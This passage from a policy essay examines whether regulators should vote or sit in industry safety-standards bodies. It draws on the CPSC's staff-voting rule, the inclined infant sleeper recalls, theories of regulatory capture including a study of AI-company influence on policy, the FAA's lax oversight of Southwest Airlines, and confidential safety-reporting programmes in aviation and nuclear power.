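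The commissioners adopted the rule 5-0 on 27 January 2016, according to CPSC's *Commission Meeting Minutes* (2016). An employee who wants to vote or lead needs prior approval from the Office of the Executive Director, which manages the staff's work. The office considers whether the role would compromise the agency's independence or impartiality, involve a conflict of interest, or appear to give someone preferential treatment. It weighs these concerns against the agency's priorities and resources and the need for staff involvement. Approval covers a particular standard, so the employee does not need approval for each vote.

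Ann Marie Buerkle, a CPSC commissioner, voted for the rule with several reservations. The idea had come from GAO rather than the staff, and in *Statement of Commissioner Ann Marie Buerkle on the Final Rule* (2016) she wondered whether the agency was fixing a problem that didn't exist. She thought that people might mistake a staff vote for the Commission's position, and that leadership duties could take engineers away from more important technical work. She saw the greatest potential for conflicts of interest in nursery products, because the CPSC has to turn those standards into law, and she urged the Executive Director to think very carefully before letting any staff vote on them.

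Buerkle also won unanimous support for a staff report, due after 14 months, on how the new roles had worked and what they had cost. At the chairman's suggestion, the commissioners made the report for official use only, so it was not intended for the public.

### How often staff vote

The CPSC lists approvals in half-yearly reports. In the first half of the 2019 fiscal year, it recorded no new approvals and two renewals. In the same period of the 2021 fiscal year, according to Edwards, it approved four new requests to vote and renewed three, and it approved one new leadership role and renewed another. Staff were then involved in standards for 78 products or product areas, so voting and leadership roles were still the exception.

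All four new votes were on products for infants: crib mattresses, bassinets, inclined sleepers and in-bed sleepers. Buerkle had wanted the most caution in this area, but a vote is also most useful to the agency here, because the text of these standards is likely to become law. The renewed leadership role was on a standard for electric room heaters, so the engineer in the heater group has a real counterpart, whose role goes beyond voting.

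Staff have not simply voted for what companies want. CPSC's *Current Staff Activities in Voluntary Standards*, which lists their letters, includes a statement explaining their votes against seven items in a single 2022 ballot on clothing storage units, such as chests of drawers. It also includes negative votes on bassinets and full-size cribs, several abstentions, and a yes vote with comments.

The rule was still in force in February 2026, when CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, last checked it for updates. By August, new commissioners had joined Acting Chairman Peter Feldman, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). A majority of commissioners could start the process of restoring the bar, which an earlier Commission removed.

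### Infant inclined sleepers

Inclined sleepers, which are padded seats or cradles that hold a baby at an angle, are a hard case for both sides of the argument, because babies died in a type of product that had an ASTM standard, and CPSC staff had worked with the ASTM group.

ASTM's standard covered sleepers with a slope of up to 30 degrees. In April 2017 the Commission proposed to make it mandatory, with one small change to a definition. Two years later, Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million of its Rock 'n Play sleepers after reports of more than 30 deaths. When the company and the CPSC repeated the recall in January 2023, they put the number of reported deaths at about 100, at least eight of them after the first recall.

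Staff could have applied to vote on inclined sleepers from March 2016, when the new rule took effect. Edwards lists the approval to vote as new in the six months beginning October 2020, well after the recall.

Giving a Commission engineer a vote earlier would probably not have saved anyone. The Commission was ready to adopt the standard in 2017, so she would most likely have voted yes. The sleepers would have stayed on sale, and their makers could have cited her vote as an endorsement. A vote is of little use to an agency that has not yet recognised the danger, and an engineer who had recognised it could have written to the group or gone to her own agency without one.

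The sleeper case also undermines the idea that an agency stays independent of a standard by not voting on it. When the Commission proposed to adopt ASTM's text, it tied itself to that text more publicly than a staff vote could have. It still changed course later in 2019, proposing to limit the slope to 10 degrees after researchers working for the CPSC concluded that none of the inclined sleepers they tested was safe for infant sleep. Its earlier support for the standard may have delayed this change, but that is hard to establish.

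The ASTM group made little progress even after CPSC staff had approval to vote. In December 2020 the subcommittee voted on removing the word "inclined" from the standard's title, introduction and scope, and the proposal received many no votes. In January 2021 the subcommittee found many of them persuasive and sent the proposal back to a task group. With so many opponents, the CPSC's vote is unlikely to have affected the result.

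Meanwhile, staff were preparing the final version of the mandatory rule and keeping the ASTM group informed about it. The employee with the vote was also the agency's contact for its work on inclined sleepers. This is the kind of double role that opponents of voting warn about, but it did not stop the agency from regulating. In June 2021 the Commission adopted the 10-degree limit without waiting for ASTM to agree. Staff voted no on another ASTM ballot on infant sleep products in January 2022. That May, Congress banned sleepers with a slope of more than 10 degrees. The recalls, the mandatory rule and the ban got these products off the market, and none of them needed a vote in the ASTM group.

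## How taking part can weaken a regulator

A nonvoting seat carries some risk of regulatory capture, because an agency can grow too close to an industry without voting. Companies influence officials mostly through conversation, data and the prospect of a job, and they can do this wherever the two sides meet regularly. The size of the risk depends partly on what counts as capture, because people often use the word for any decision that a company likes.

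### Capture, persuasion and cooperation

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation, because the state can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. The standard example is a licence that only large, established firms can afford. On this view, a captured agency may be very strict with the firms that established ones want to keep out. Later researchers extended the idea to agencies that regulate too weakly, which is usually the greater danger in safety regulation.

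*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on this later work and sets two conditions for capture. The outcome must go against the public interest, and industry influence must have produced it. The outcome can be a weak rule or a good rule that the agency doesn't enforce. A mistake that an agency makes without industry influence isn't capture, and neither is a rule that companies lobbied for but that benefits the public.

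Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, thought that people made the accusation too easily. Their test asks anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

1. What the public interest required, in terms specific enough for others to dispute.
2. That policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
3. That the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

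Intent is the hardest part of capture to show, because companies rarely leave evidence of it. For instance, the CPSC made a serious mistake when it proposed to adopt ASTM's standard for inclined sleepers, but calling this capture would require evidence that the manufacturers had steered the agency. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. A weakly captured agency is still worth repairing because it still does some good.

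A regulator persuaded by good evidence can look much the same from outside as one who has been misled. Suppose a heater company shows a regulator's engineer that a proposed dust test gives different results each time, even on the same switch. If she drops the test for that reason, the company saves money, but it is also right. If the company instead ran ten trials and showed her only the three that went badly, she makes the same decision, but the company has misled her. A reasonable check is whether she would still decide the same way after seeing all the company's data and hearing from someone with the opposite interest.

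Lawful cooperation also benefits companies. An agency may agree in advance to waive penalties for firms that report their own violations and fix the cause. The public gives up some fines in exchange for safer products, which can be worthwhile, but not if officials keep waiving penalties after they stop checking that firms have fixed the cause.

### Routes that need no vote

The heater engineer's agency can test a switch in its own laboratory, but the companies hold most of the complaints and returned products that would help it know what to test for. The companies can therefore influence her by choosing what to share. Wei and colleagues call this information management, which includes withholding data and giving misleading data.

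Companies can also influence which questions come up. If the group's work plan covers only the switch and the warning label, nobody will propose a safer power cord, so nobody has to vote against it. Agenda-setting of this kind is difficult to spot in the minutes. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else and officials tend to lose.

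Another interviewee described industry consensus as "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it. This is awkward for an agency that takes part in an industry safety body, because the body exists to produce consensus, and the agency's presence at meetings makes that consensus look broader than it was.

Shared identity can weaken a regulator more slowly. In 2013 the legal scholar James Kwak described a pattern in financial regulation that he called cultural capture. He suggested that officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people they know socially, and people of higher status. A regulator's engineer who has spent four years in meetings with industry engineers, many of them better paid and more expert, may come to share their sense of what is reasonable. Nobody has to act in bad faith, and the companies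 may benefit from her change of view without having intended it, so cultural capture is hard to fit into Carpenter and Moss's test.

The prospect of a future job could also influence the engineer, because the companies taking part are the employers most likely to value what she knows. She can realise this without receiving an offer. The effect could go either way, since a reputation for being tough and competent may also attract employers, but few people would choose to humiliate a firm they hoped to join.

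Finally, an agency may be reluctant to criticise work it took part in. If its staff attended two years of meetings and the standard then fails, people will ask why they didn't object. The agency can avoid the question by deciding that the standard is good enough. Unlike the other routes, this one requires no effort from the companies, so on its own it would be an institutional failing rather than capture.

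### What AI policy experts see

Wei and colleagues studied which routes matter most in US policy on general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staffers, five with academics and researchers, six with people in American civil society, and four with people at European and British think tanks. They didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

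The interviewer showed each person a list of possible routes and asked which were important. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the other two settled disagreements. Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 of the 17 interviews, lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13, influence through academics in ten, and information management in nine. Seven experts mentioned the status of AI executives and engineers, four mentioned donations and gifts, and none mentioned threats. Only one mentioned procedural obstruction, suggesting that some companies might be deliberately slowing down AI standards bodies.

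This ranking is useful but rough. It counts how many experts thought a route mattered and doesn't measure how much policy changed as a result. Showing the experts a list may also have influenced their answers. The sample wasn't random, and it left out the companies' side. The interviews took place before anyone was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the US, the UK or the EU, so the experts had little to say about how companies might weaken enforcement. Most of them did not think that companies had already captured US AI policy. Their main fear was weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, which is the behavior Stigler would have expected.

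Industry members can easily use agenda-setting and information management in a committee where the regulator has no vote. The interviews gave less support for cultural capture in one respect, as no interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance, but regulators had not yet worked with the industry for very long.

### Southwest Airlines

The Southwest Airlines case shows in more detail how closeness to a company can affect enforcement. It began with an airworthiness directive, a binding FAA order about a known danger in a type of aircraft. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later required airlines to inspect older 737s for fuselage cracks every 4,500 flights, and an aircraft that misses the inspection may not fly.

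On 14 March 2007 Southwest discovered that it had missed inspections required by an FAA directive, and it told the FAA the next day. *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that 46 aircraft had flown in violation of the directive for up to nine months, carrying an estimated six million passengers.

The airline reported this to the FAA's principal maintenance inspector, who led the agency's oversight of Southwest's maintenance. He should have kept the aircraft on the ground. Instead he let them fly and encouraged the airline to use the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme, under which a company that reports its own violation can avoid a penalty. The aircraft made another 1,451 flights, carrying about 145,000 passengers, before Southwest finished the inspections on 23 March. It found cracks in five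 of the aircraft.

Scovel (2008), the department's Inspector General, told Congress in *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* that the programme required a company to stop the violation immediately and propose a comprehensive solution, with a timetable and a follow-up audit. In its disclosure of 19 March, Southwest claimed that it had stopped. The supervisor knew that this was untrue but accepted the disclosure. He also accepted the proposed solution, which was to counsel staff on the importance of reviewing documents properly and to add one employee, and he closed the case within weeks. The programme let him do all this without a manager's approval. The FAA didn't obtain the aircraft's registration numbers until November, so for eight months it couldn't check whether Southwest had named the right aircraft.

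Scovel counted eight violations of four directives at the airline between December 2006 and March 2008, and the FAA accepted five of them into the programme.

Two inspectors in the same FAA office, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, eventually took their complaints to Congress. One of them had raised concerns about Southwest's compliance as early as 2003. On 22 March 2007, at Chicago's Midway airport, one of the inspectors saw a mechanic repairing a crack in an aircraft that had flown the day before and that he believed was on the airline's list.

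The FAA's internal reviews had found by April 2007 that the supervisor was complicit, but the agency didn't begin enforcement action against Southwest until November. Meanwhile, someone had made an anonymous complaint against one of the whistleblowers. The office's manager said the supervisor had indicated that it came from a Southwest representative. Nobody substantiated the complaint. The FAA took the whistleblower off his oversight duties for five months while it investigated, but only moved the supervisor to another office.

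In March 2008, shortly before a congressional hearing, the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, or about $1.70 for each passenger who had flown on an uninspected aircraft.

### What the investigators concluded

The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA office overseeing Southwest Airlines had developed an "overly collaborative relationship" with the airline. One reason was that a single inspector could both accept and close a disclosure. Another was that an FAA inspector who had reported directly to a supervisor in that office left to become Southwest's regulatory compliance manager, with only two weeks between the jobs. He then managed the airline's disclosures and acted as its contact with his former office.

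The office had also fallen behind on ordinary inspections. It hadn't reviewed Southwest's system for complying with directives since 1999 and hadn't done 21 key inspections for at least five years. The Inspector General partly blamed a 2003 FAA initiative that treated airlines and other aviation businesses as the agency's customers, even though the agency was meant to protect passengers.

The Secretary of Transportation also appointed a panel of five outsiders, the Independent Review Team, which met more than 400 FAA employees and the managers of nine airlines over four months. In *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (Stimpson, Babbitt and colleagues, 2008), the team judged that the office had been dysfunctional for years. Some of its staff believed in enforcement and others in partnership. The team thought the FAA should have decided who was right instead of treating the dispute as a clash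 of personalities and prescribing team-building exercises.

The panel nevertheless defended voluntary disclosure. It compared the FAA's programme with those of nine other federal agencies and found the FAA's conditions stricter than most. It thought the FAA needed to follow its own rules.

It is less clear how far the problem extended beyond Southwest. FAA executives told Congress that it was specific to one office. The Inspector General replied that the FAA couldn't know this, because it lacked the same controls everywhere. He had also found that an inspector who raised concerns about Northwest Airlines had been treated similarly. The panel found no other office as troubled, but it couldn't compel witnesses and had no time for a survey. It did hear that one inspector had begun most of the enforcement actions against a major airline, and it often heard people describe enforcement-minded inspectors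 as "rogue".

The FAA may then have overcorrected. It audited other airlines, and within days of the hearing American Airlines had grounded more than 350 aircraft over the way their wiring was secured. The airline cancelled 3,100 flights. FAA staff denied that the criticism had affected their response, but most of the airline officials the panel interviewed thought the agency had become unusually literal.

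### What the case shows about a seat

On Carpenter and Moss's test, the public interest is easy to establish here because the FAA had already decided that uninspected aircraft should not fly. Letting them fly clearly favoured Southwest, but intent is harder to establish. The airline asked for time to finish the inspections, gave the FAA a false statement, and hired a former inspector to deal with his old colleagues. But according to Stimpson and colleagues, the supervisor admitted that he had been wrong and said he had feared "negative consequences for the FAA" if he grounded the aircraft. Capture is plausible, but an official's wish to protect his agency from embarrassment would explain much of the same conduct.

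An agency with a seat on a safety body might be reluctant to act for a reason similar to the one he gives. Grounding 46 aircraft would probably have led people to ask what the FAA had been doing while the planes flew uninspected.

The case is much weaker evidence that a nonvoting seat causes this kind of failure. The supervisor wasn't a member of an industry body. He dealt with one airline full time and could waive its penalties by himself. The heater engineer meets many competing companies a few times a year, and someone else in her agency decides on recalls. The competitors may also watch each other, since a company that has paid for a good switch has little reason to help a rival hide a bad one. The FAA also took part in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team at the time, and neither investigation blamed that work for what happened at Southwest.

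The case is good evidence that cooperation can weaken enforcement even when the regulator has no vote, but we can't infer much from it about how often a committee seat would have that effect. It suggests that the danger is greatest when the official who cooperates with a company also decides whether to punish it.

### What weaker enforcement costs

If industry bodies kept companies safe without help, a softer regulator might not matter much. Two studies suggest that they don't.

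In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox published a study of Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry's trade association created in the late 1980s. Members promised to follow codes of practice on safety and the environment, but the association had no explicit penalties for breaking them. King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms over about a decade, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the federal government. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Firms chose whether to join, so the programme may not have caused the difference. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that membership alone makes a firm try harder, and it fits the worry that some firms joined for the programme's reputation and left the work to others.

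In a 2010 study, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act to examine when plants that had committed to policing themselves followed through. Plants were more likely to do so when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had poor compliance records or had made the commitment under an explicit threat of penalties. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

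Neither study tested what happens when a regulator joins an industry body. But if taking part leads an agency to inspect less, the Short and Toffel result implies that the companies' own commitments will suffer too. Their finding about threats also gives some support to cooperation, because it suggests that an agency doesn't need to threaten companies in every meeting, provided it keeps inspecting them.

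### What an agency gains by taking part

A regulator that stays away from an industry's safety work can also become weaker, because it knows less. Stimpson and colleagues make this argument for aviation. Accidents are now so rare that an agency can't learn enough from them, so it needs to hear about the small failures that might lead to one. Usually only the people involved know about these failures, so the agency depends on their reports.

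The safety record is consistent with this. In the mid-1990s about 45 people died for every 100 million passengers on US airlines. From 2003 to 2007, after the FAA and the industry had begun to cooperate more closely, the figure was about 2.5. But the rate had already fallen from more than 1,300 just after the Second World War to its mid-1990s level, mostly without cooperative programmes. Jet engines and better warning systems contributed a lot to that earlier decline, and new technology continued to help later. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Applauds Secretary Peters' Actions to Improve FAA Safety Programs* (2008) called the American approach a model for the world. That is a fair description of the results, but it doesn't show how much cooperation contributed to them.

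Expertise is a more straightforward benefit. An engineer who has heard designers argue about a switch will understand it better than one who has only read the finished standard, and will be harder to mislead. Wei and colleagues also accept that some industry participation in policy is desirable for this reason.

Early warning is only useful if the agency acts on it, though. At Southwest, the FAA learned of the missed inspections one day after the airline did, but the aircraft kept flying because the person who received the warning chose not to act. Taking part is therefore worth most to an agency that inspects regularly and has someone outside the relationship who can order action. Without these, the agency may learn of a danger and still do nothing.

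### Remedies

The Inspector General recommended rotating supervisory inspectors to address relationships that had become too close. The FAA refused, mainly because inspectors and their families would have to move. It estimated that rotating everyone every three years would cost $129.3 million a year, or $12 million for principal inspectors alone. The review team proposed a cheaper alternative, in which managers from other regions would review any airline office whose leadership had not changed for three years and could recommend new managers if they found a problem. The Secretary of Transportation told the FAA to carry out all 13 of the team's recommendations, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Secretary of Transportation Mary E. Peters Announces New Steps* (2008).

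Southwest's later history suggests that new staff are not enough, since rotating inspectors does not address pressure from senior FAA leaders. More than a decade later, an internal FAA investigation found mismanagement and a lack of oversight at the office responsible for the airline, despite changes of managers and staff over the years. AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* reports that inspectors had found the airline intimidating and that senior FAA leaders had interfered with the office between 2018 and 2020.

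Rotation would be much easier on a standards committee, since an engineer can move from heaters to toasters without relocating. But her replacement will know less about the switch and its history than anyone else in the room, and will depend more on what the companies tell him. Replacing her after a standard is finished, rather than halfway through, would reduce this loss of knowledge.

A cooling-off period deals more directly with future jobs. After the Southwest case, the FAA agreed to start writing a rule that would bar former inspectors, for two years, from representing an airline they had inspected. They could still take the job, but they would be less useful to the airline for gaining access to their old office. The rule probably wouldn't deter a company that wanted their technical knowledge, and there is no good reason it should.

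Published meeting records can help with agenda-setting if they show what people proposed and what the group declined to discuss. They also protect an official who objected. But most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency requirements were enough to curb industry influence. One thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Records can also contain false statements. If the FAA had published Southwest's disclosure in March 2007, the public would have read, wrongly, that the airline had stopped flying the aircraft.

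Members who represent the public interest, such as consumer groups or independent laboratories, can disagree with both the companies and the agency and raise questions that neither would think to ask. They are most useful before the group has settled its work plan, and one expert told Wei and colleagues that the stage before anyone drafts a law may matter most for the same reason. But a consumer group with two employees can't attend every meeting or test 20 heaters, and it will struggle against companies that can do both. Public-interest members therefore need money that doesn't come from the industry and access to the same data as everyone else. Without these, their presence may do some harm by making an industry standard look more widely supported than it is.

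A second signature would have stopped the Southwest supervisor more directly than any of these measures. From May 2008 the FAA required an office manager to approve each disclosure and a senior airline official to sign it. An agency on a safety body can apply the same principle by having someone who doesn't attend the meetings decide how to respond to dangers raised there. That person may still be under pressure from the agency's leaders, so staff also need a safe way to complain outside their own office. The Inspector General wanted the FAA to create an independent unit for this. The review team disagreed because employees already had plenty of hotlines, but the Southwest whistleblowers had complained for years before anyone with enough authority listened.

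## Confidential safety information and the duty to enforce

An outside official can decide what to do about a danger only if the person who heard of it is free to pass it on. The heater engineer may not be free to do so, because companies in her working group may talk openly only when they expect their remarks to stay confidential. If she keeps their confidence, she could be keeping quiet about a fire risk in 200,000 homes.

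### From disclosure to decision

Once the designer has mentioned the sticking switch, the agency effectively knows about it too, because the engineer was there as its representative. After a fatal fire, a congressional committee would not accept the excuse that she hadn't told anyone.

She can act, stay silent or pass the matter on. If she acted, perhaps by asking the company for its complaint records the next morning, the other designers would become wary of her. If she stayed silent, the heaters would remain in use, and the company might conclude that the agency doesn't mind. Passing the matter to the agency's recall staff would leave the decision to someone else, but the company won't care which official sends the letter. If the recall staff use the remark to fine the company, the group will become just as cautious.

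The choice between keeping a confidence and enforcing the rules is easier when the law already requires the company to report the fault. US nuclear plants, for example, must report significant violations and safety deficiencies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). A promise of confidentiality then matters only for information the company doesn't have to report, and the agency should decide before the meeting what it will do with that information.

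### What an agency can promise

Protection from public disclosure means the agency doesn't publish what a company tells it. The agency can still use the information and can still fine the company. This promise keeps a fault hidden from newspapers, competitors and injured customers' lawyers.

Protection from penalty is a form of use protection, which limits how a regulator may use volunteered information. The regulator agrees not to punish a company based on the company's own report, but it can still impose a fine if an inspector finds the same fault independently.

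Full immunity goes further. The agency won't punish a company at all for a fault it has voluntarily reported, even if an inspector had already found it.

An agency can combine secrecy with either of the other promises, and the right mix depends on what people fear. A pilot who has made a mistake may worry mainly about losing his licence, while a company with a famous brand may worry more about bad publicity than about a fine.

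None of these promises needs to stop the agency from ordering a repair or a recall, and an agency should not make one that does. But a recall can cost more than a penalty. Suppose a recall would cost the heater maker $15 for each of its 200,000 heaters, or $3 million, and the likely fine is $500,000. Protection from penalty would remove the fine but not the cost of the recall, so the designer's employer may still prefer him to say nothing.

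### An illustration with 100 faults

Suppose an industry's products have 100 faults, each of which breaks a rule. Inspectors find 10 of them and are as likely to find a volunteered fault as a hidden one. The agency gets every fault it knows about fixed, and nobody fixes the rest. All the figures are invented, including the number of faults that companies volunteer under each rule.

| Rule | Volunteered | Volunteered and also found by inspectors | Fixed | Penalties imposed | Penalties forgone |
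|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10 | 1 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Protection from penalty | 60 | 6 | 64 | 10 | 54 |
| Full immunity | 70 | 7 | 73 | 3 | 70 |

With protection from penalty, inspectors find six of the 60 volunteered faults and four others. The agency therefore knows about 64 faults and can penalise the ten that its inspectors found. It forgoes penalties for the other 54, but without protection it would never have heard of most of them. Compared with no protection, it imposes nine fewer penalties and gets 45 more faults fixed.

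Full immunity is a worse choice than protection from penalty. It gets nine more faults fixed, but the agency loses seven penalties for faults that its inspectors had found by themselves. If immunity brought in no extra reports, the agency would lose six penalties and gain nothing in return.

The table also assumes that companies are equally careful under every rule, which may not be true. Full immunity leaves 27 percent of faults unfixed, while protection from penalty leaves 36 percent. If immunity made companies careless enough to produce 134 faults instead of 100, slightly more than 36 would remain unfixed, and immunity would no longer do better than protection from penalty. Under protection from penalty, faults would have to rise from 100 to 225 before as many stayed unfixed as with no protection. An agency can reduce the risk of carelessness by refusing to protect deliberate or reckless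 violations.

### How aviation keeps reports secret

US aviation law deals with disclosure and punishment separately. The U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* overrides other disclosure laws. Once the FAA Administrator makes certain findings, it bars the FAA, and anyone who receives the information from the FAA, from disclosing safety information that people have volunteered. The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) established the rules for applying the statute, which are in 14 CFR part 193.

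The federal regulation *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*, published online in the eCFR, lists the findings the FAA must make before it protects information. The FAA must find that people provide the information voluntarily, that it concerns safety or security, and that disclosure would discourage them from providing it. It must also find that the information helps it do its job and that secrecy is consistent with its safety duties. Once the information is protected, the FAA refuses requests for it under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that normally gives the public access to federal records. If someone subpoenas the information, the FAA consults the company that supplied it and waits for a court order unless both agree to release it. Another agency can have the information only if it explains in writing why it needs it and promises to keep it secret.

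In 2005 the FAA used this power for the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which the agency and the industry decide on safety measures by consensus. The team's plan had 47 measures at the time. The order, *Commercial Aviation Safety Team Safety Enhancements* (Federal Register, 2005), protects information on whether a company or crew member has adopted a measure, how they did so and what resulted. It also protects databases, reports based on the information, and data on emerging dangers. The protection lasts indefinitely.

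The FAA can still disclose some confidential safety information. It can publish summaries that don't identify anyone, and it can release information to explain a change in its rules. It can also share information with the team's members when this is necessary to correct a condition that may compromise safety or to get a measure adopted more fully. Members outside government must first promise to protect the information and share it only with people who need it.

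The proposal drew only three comments. Two came from industry supporters, one of whom warned that some airlines might not participate without clear protection. The third commenter thought the team had already finished its work. No one argued on behalf of passengers who might want to know which airlines had not adopted a measure.

The order contains no promise about penalties. This hardly matters for most of the information, because the measures are voluntary and an airline that ignores one has broken no rule. But the order also covers incident data, including employees' reports of their own mistakes. Some of those mistakes are violations, so the employees need a separate promise about penalties.

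### The Aviation Safety Action Program

That promise comes from the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), guidance for programmes in which airline and repair-shop employees report safety problems. Suppose a mechanic realises after his shift that he fitted the wrong part. He reports this to the programme's manager, who passes the report to a committee made up of a company manager, a union representative and an FAA inspector. They investigate and decide whether to accept the report. If they do, they may send the mechanic for retraining. Once he has completed it, they close the case and the FAA takes no action against him.

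The committee works by consensus, which means that every voting member must find the result acceptable, even if not ideal. The FAA inspector is a voting member, and if the committee can't agree on a report that involves an apparent violation, the inspector alone decides whether to accept it. This is a much stronger position than a nonvoting seat, and it suits a committee that decides how to handle individual violations.

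The committee must exclude reports of reckless or intentional violations, with a narrow exception for pilots who break a rule to deal with an emergency. It also excludes anything that appears to involve crime, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsification, and anything an employee did outside the job. It can exclude someone who keeps making the same mistake. An employee who fails to complete the retraining loses the protection.

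The FAA's options depend on why the report was excluded. If the report involves suspected crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification, the FAA can use all of it as evidence and may send it to the police. For other exclusions, such as a reckless violation, the inspector can tell the investigators only the basic facts: the date, the place, the flight, the aircraft and the apparent violation. Apart from some information about corrective action, the investigators can't use anything else from the report or the committee to build their case. The committee can also reopen a closed case if new evidence shows that it should have excluded the report.

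An employee whose report the committee accepts gets close to full immunity. Even if the FAA already has evidence from air traffic control and has opened an enforcement case, it transfers the case to its inspector on the committee, and the promise of no action still applies. This is probably reasonable for a mechanic's honest mistake, because a fine would teach him little that retraining wouldn't. It would be much harder to defend for a company that had saved money by skipping repairs.

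Companies don't get the same treatment as employees. If an employee's report reveals a violation by the airline, the FAA may handle it through the separate voluntary disclosure programme, which an FAA supervisor misused at Southwest Airlines. An airline can enter that programme even if the FAA has already learned of the violation from the employee, which is fairly generous. If the committee recommends a change to the airline's procedures, the airline can decline, but the reason must be recorded in the programme's database.

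The 2020 guidance also relaxed the programme by giving committees discretion to accept late reports and letting the FAA inspector skip meetings that deal only with routine matters. Under a 2018 law, committees start by presuming that a report qualifies.

The FAA says that it could not otherwise obtain much of the data. This is plausible, especially for a near miss that only two pilots know about, but an agency can't count the reports it would have missed. The FAA also keeps the programme's quarterly results from the public, so outsiders can't easily check its claim.

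### How nuclear power keeps ratings secret

The nuclear industry relies more on keeping its own assessments private, including the grades that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives each plant, than on promises about penalties. According to GAO, the evaluation reports went to the member utilities and to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an industry-sponsored group that insured utilities against property damage and the cost of replacement power. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an insurer can charge riskier customers more or refuse to cover them. A bad report could therefore cost a utility money without the public hearing of it.

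INPO officials told GAO that publication would make plant staff less candid and utilities more defensive. They also thought a utility facing public criticism might aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence. The worry about candour is convincing, since a plant manager who expects his remarks to be published will choose them carefully. It is less obvious that publicity would make a utility lower its aims, and INPO had an interest in avoiding outside scrutiny.

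A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to obtain some of INPO's reports on plant incidents. In 1990 a federal judge ruled that the NRC could withhold them, partly because breaking its promise to INPO would make the agency less effective. An appeals court upheld the result in 1992.

The NRC can see more of INPO's information than the public can. Under the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO, NRC inspectors can read a plant's evaluation report at the plant, and NRC staff can observe an evaluation if the utility agrees. The two organisations also meet to exchange information. The NRC publishes the minutes of these meetings and can't use them to seek INPO's advice on regulation.

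At the time of GAO's audit, NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports but could not copy them, take them away or base regulatory action on them. The ban on copies probably also helped keep the reports secret, since NRC staff acknowledged that they would have to release any report in the agency's possession if the Freedom of Information Act required it. The duty to read every report dated from August 1990, after a congressional subcommittee complained that the NRC had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire for full power without reviewing certain INPO reports on its safety.

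Under its agreement with INPO, the NRC is to pursue INPO's findings only for significant safety problems that it can't reasonably deal with otherwise, because INPO has its own ways of getting its members to fix problems. The agreement isn't legally binding, and the NRC may depart from it whenever its duties require, after warning INPO if that is practical.

The two organisations have continued to work together. By 2018 they were meeting under a newer agreement, dated September 2013, according to *Summary of the 2018 Annual United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission/Institute of Nuclear* (Salgado, 2018). They also prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention on* (2026), which describes American nuclear safety for other countries.

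### Why INPO needs the NRC

A stubborn chief executive can ignore pressure from INPO and the other utilities for a while, but not pressure from the NRC, which can fine a utility or revoke its licence.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania needed both INPO's criticism and NRC enforcement. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. The effects of the criticism and the shutdown are hard to separate, but the criticism had achieved much less while the plant was running.

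This support depends on the NRC continuing to do its own work, and the agency has sometimes been tempted to do less. In 1981 it conducted special management inspections at ten plants. The next year it decided to cut these to three to six a year because INPO was doing similar and more thorough evaluations. By 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

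GAO found that the public missed safety information when the NRC left warnings to INPO. The NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year to warn plants of potential problems, but over two years it dropped about 12 others because INPO had already warned the industry. One concerned relief valves with wrongly set nozzles at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. Because INPO's reports were secret, the plants got the warning but people living near them did not. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of INPO's warnings. The 2007 agreement follows this recommendation only in part. The NRC can't withhold a notice solely because INPO has covered the problem, but it can count that as one of its reasons.

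The NRC is now considering a much larger reduction. In March, Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (2026) reported a proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 percent, with a 56 percent cut for emergency preparedness. The five commissioners still had to approve it. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argued that many inspections find little because plants have good practices. An NRC staff member said, "We have found stuff the plants did not find", but did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident.

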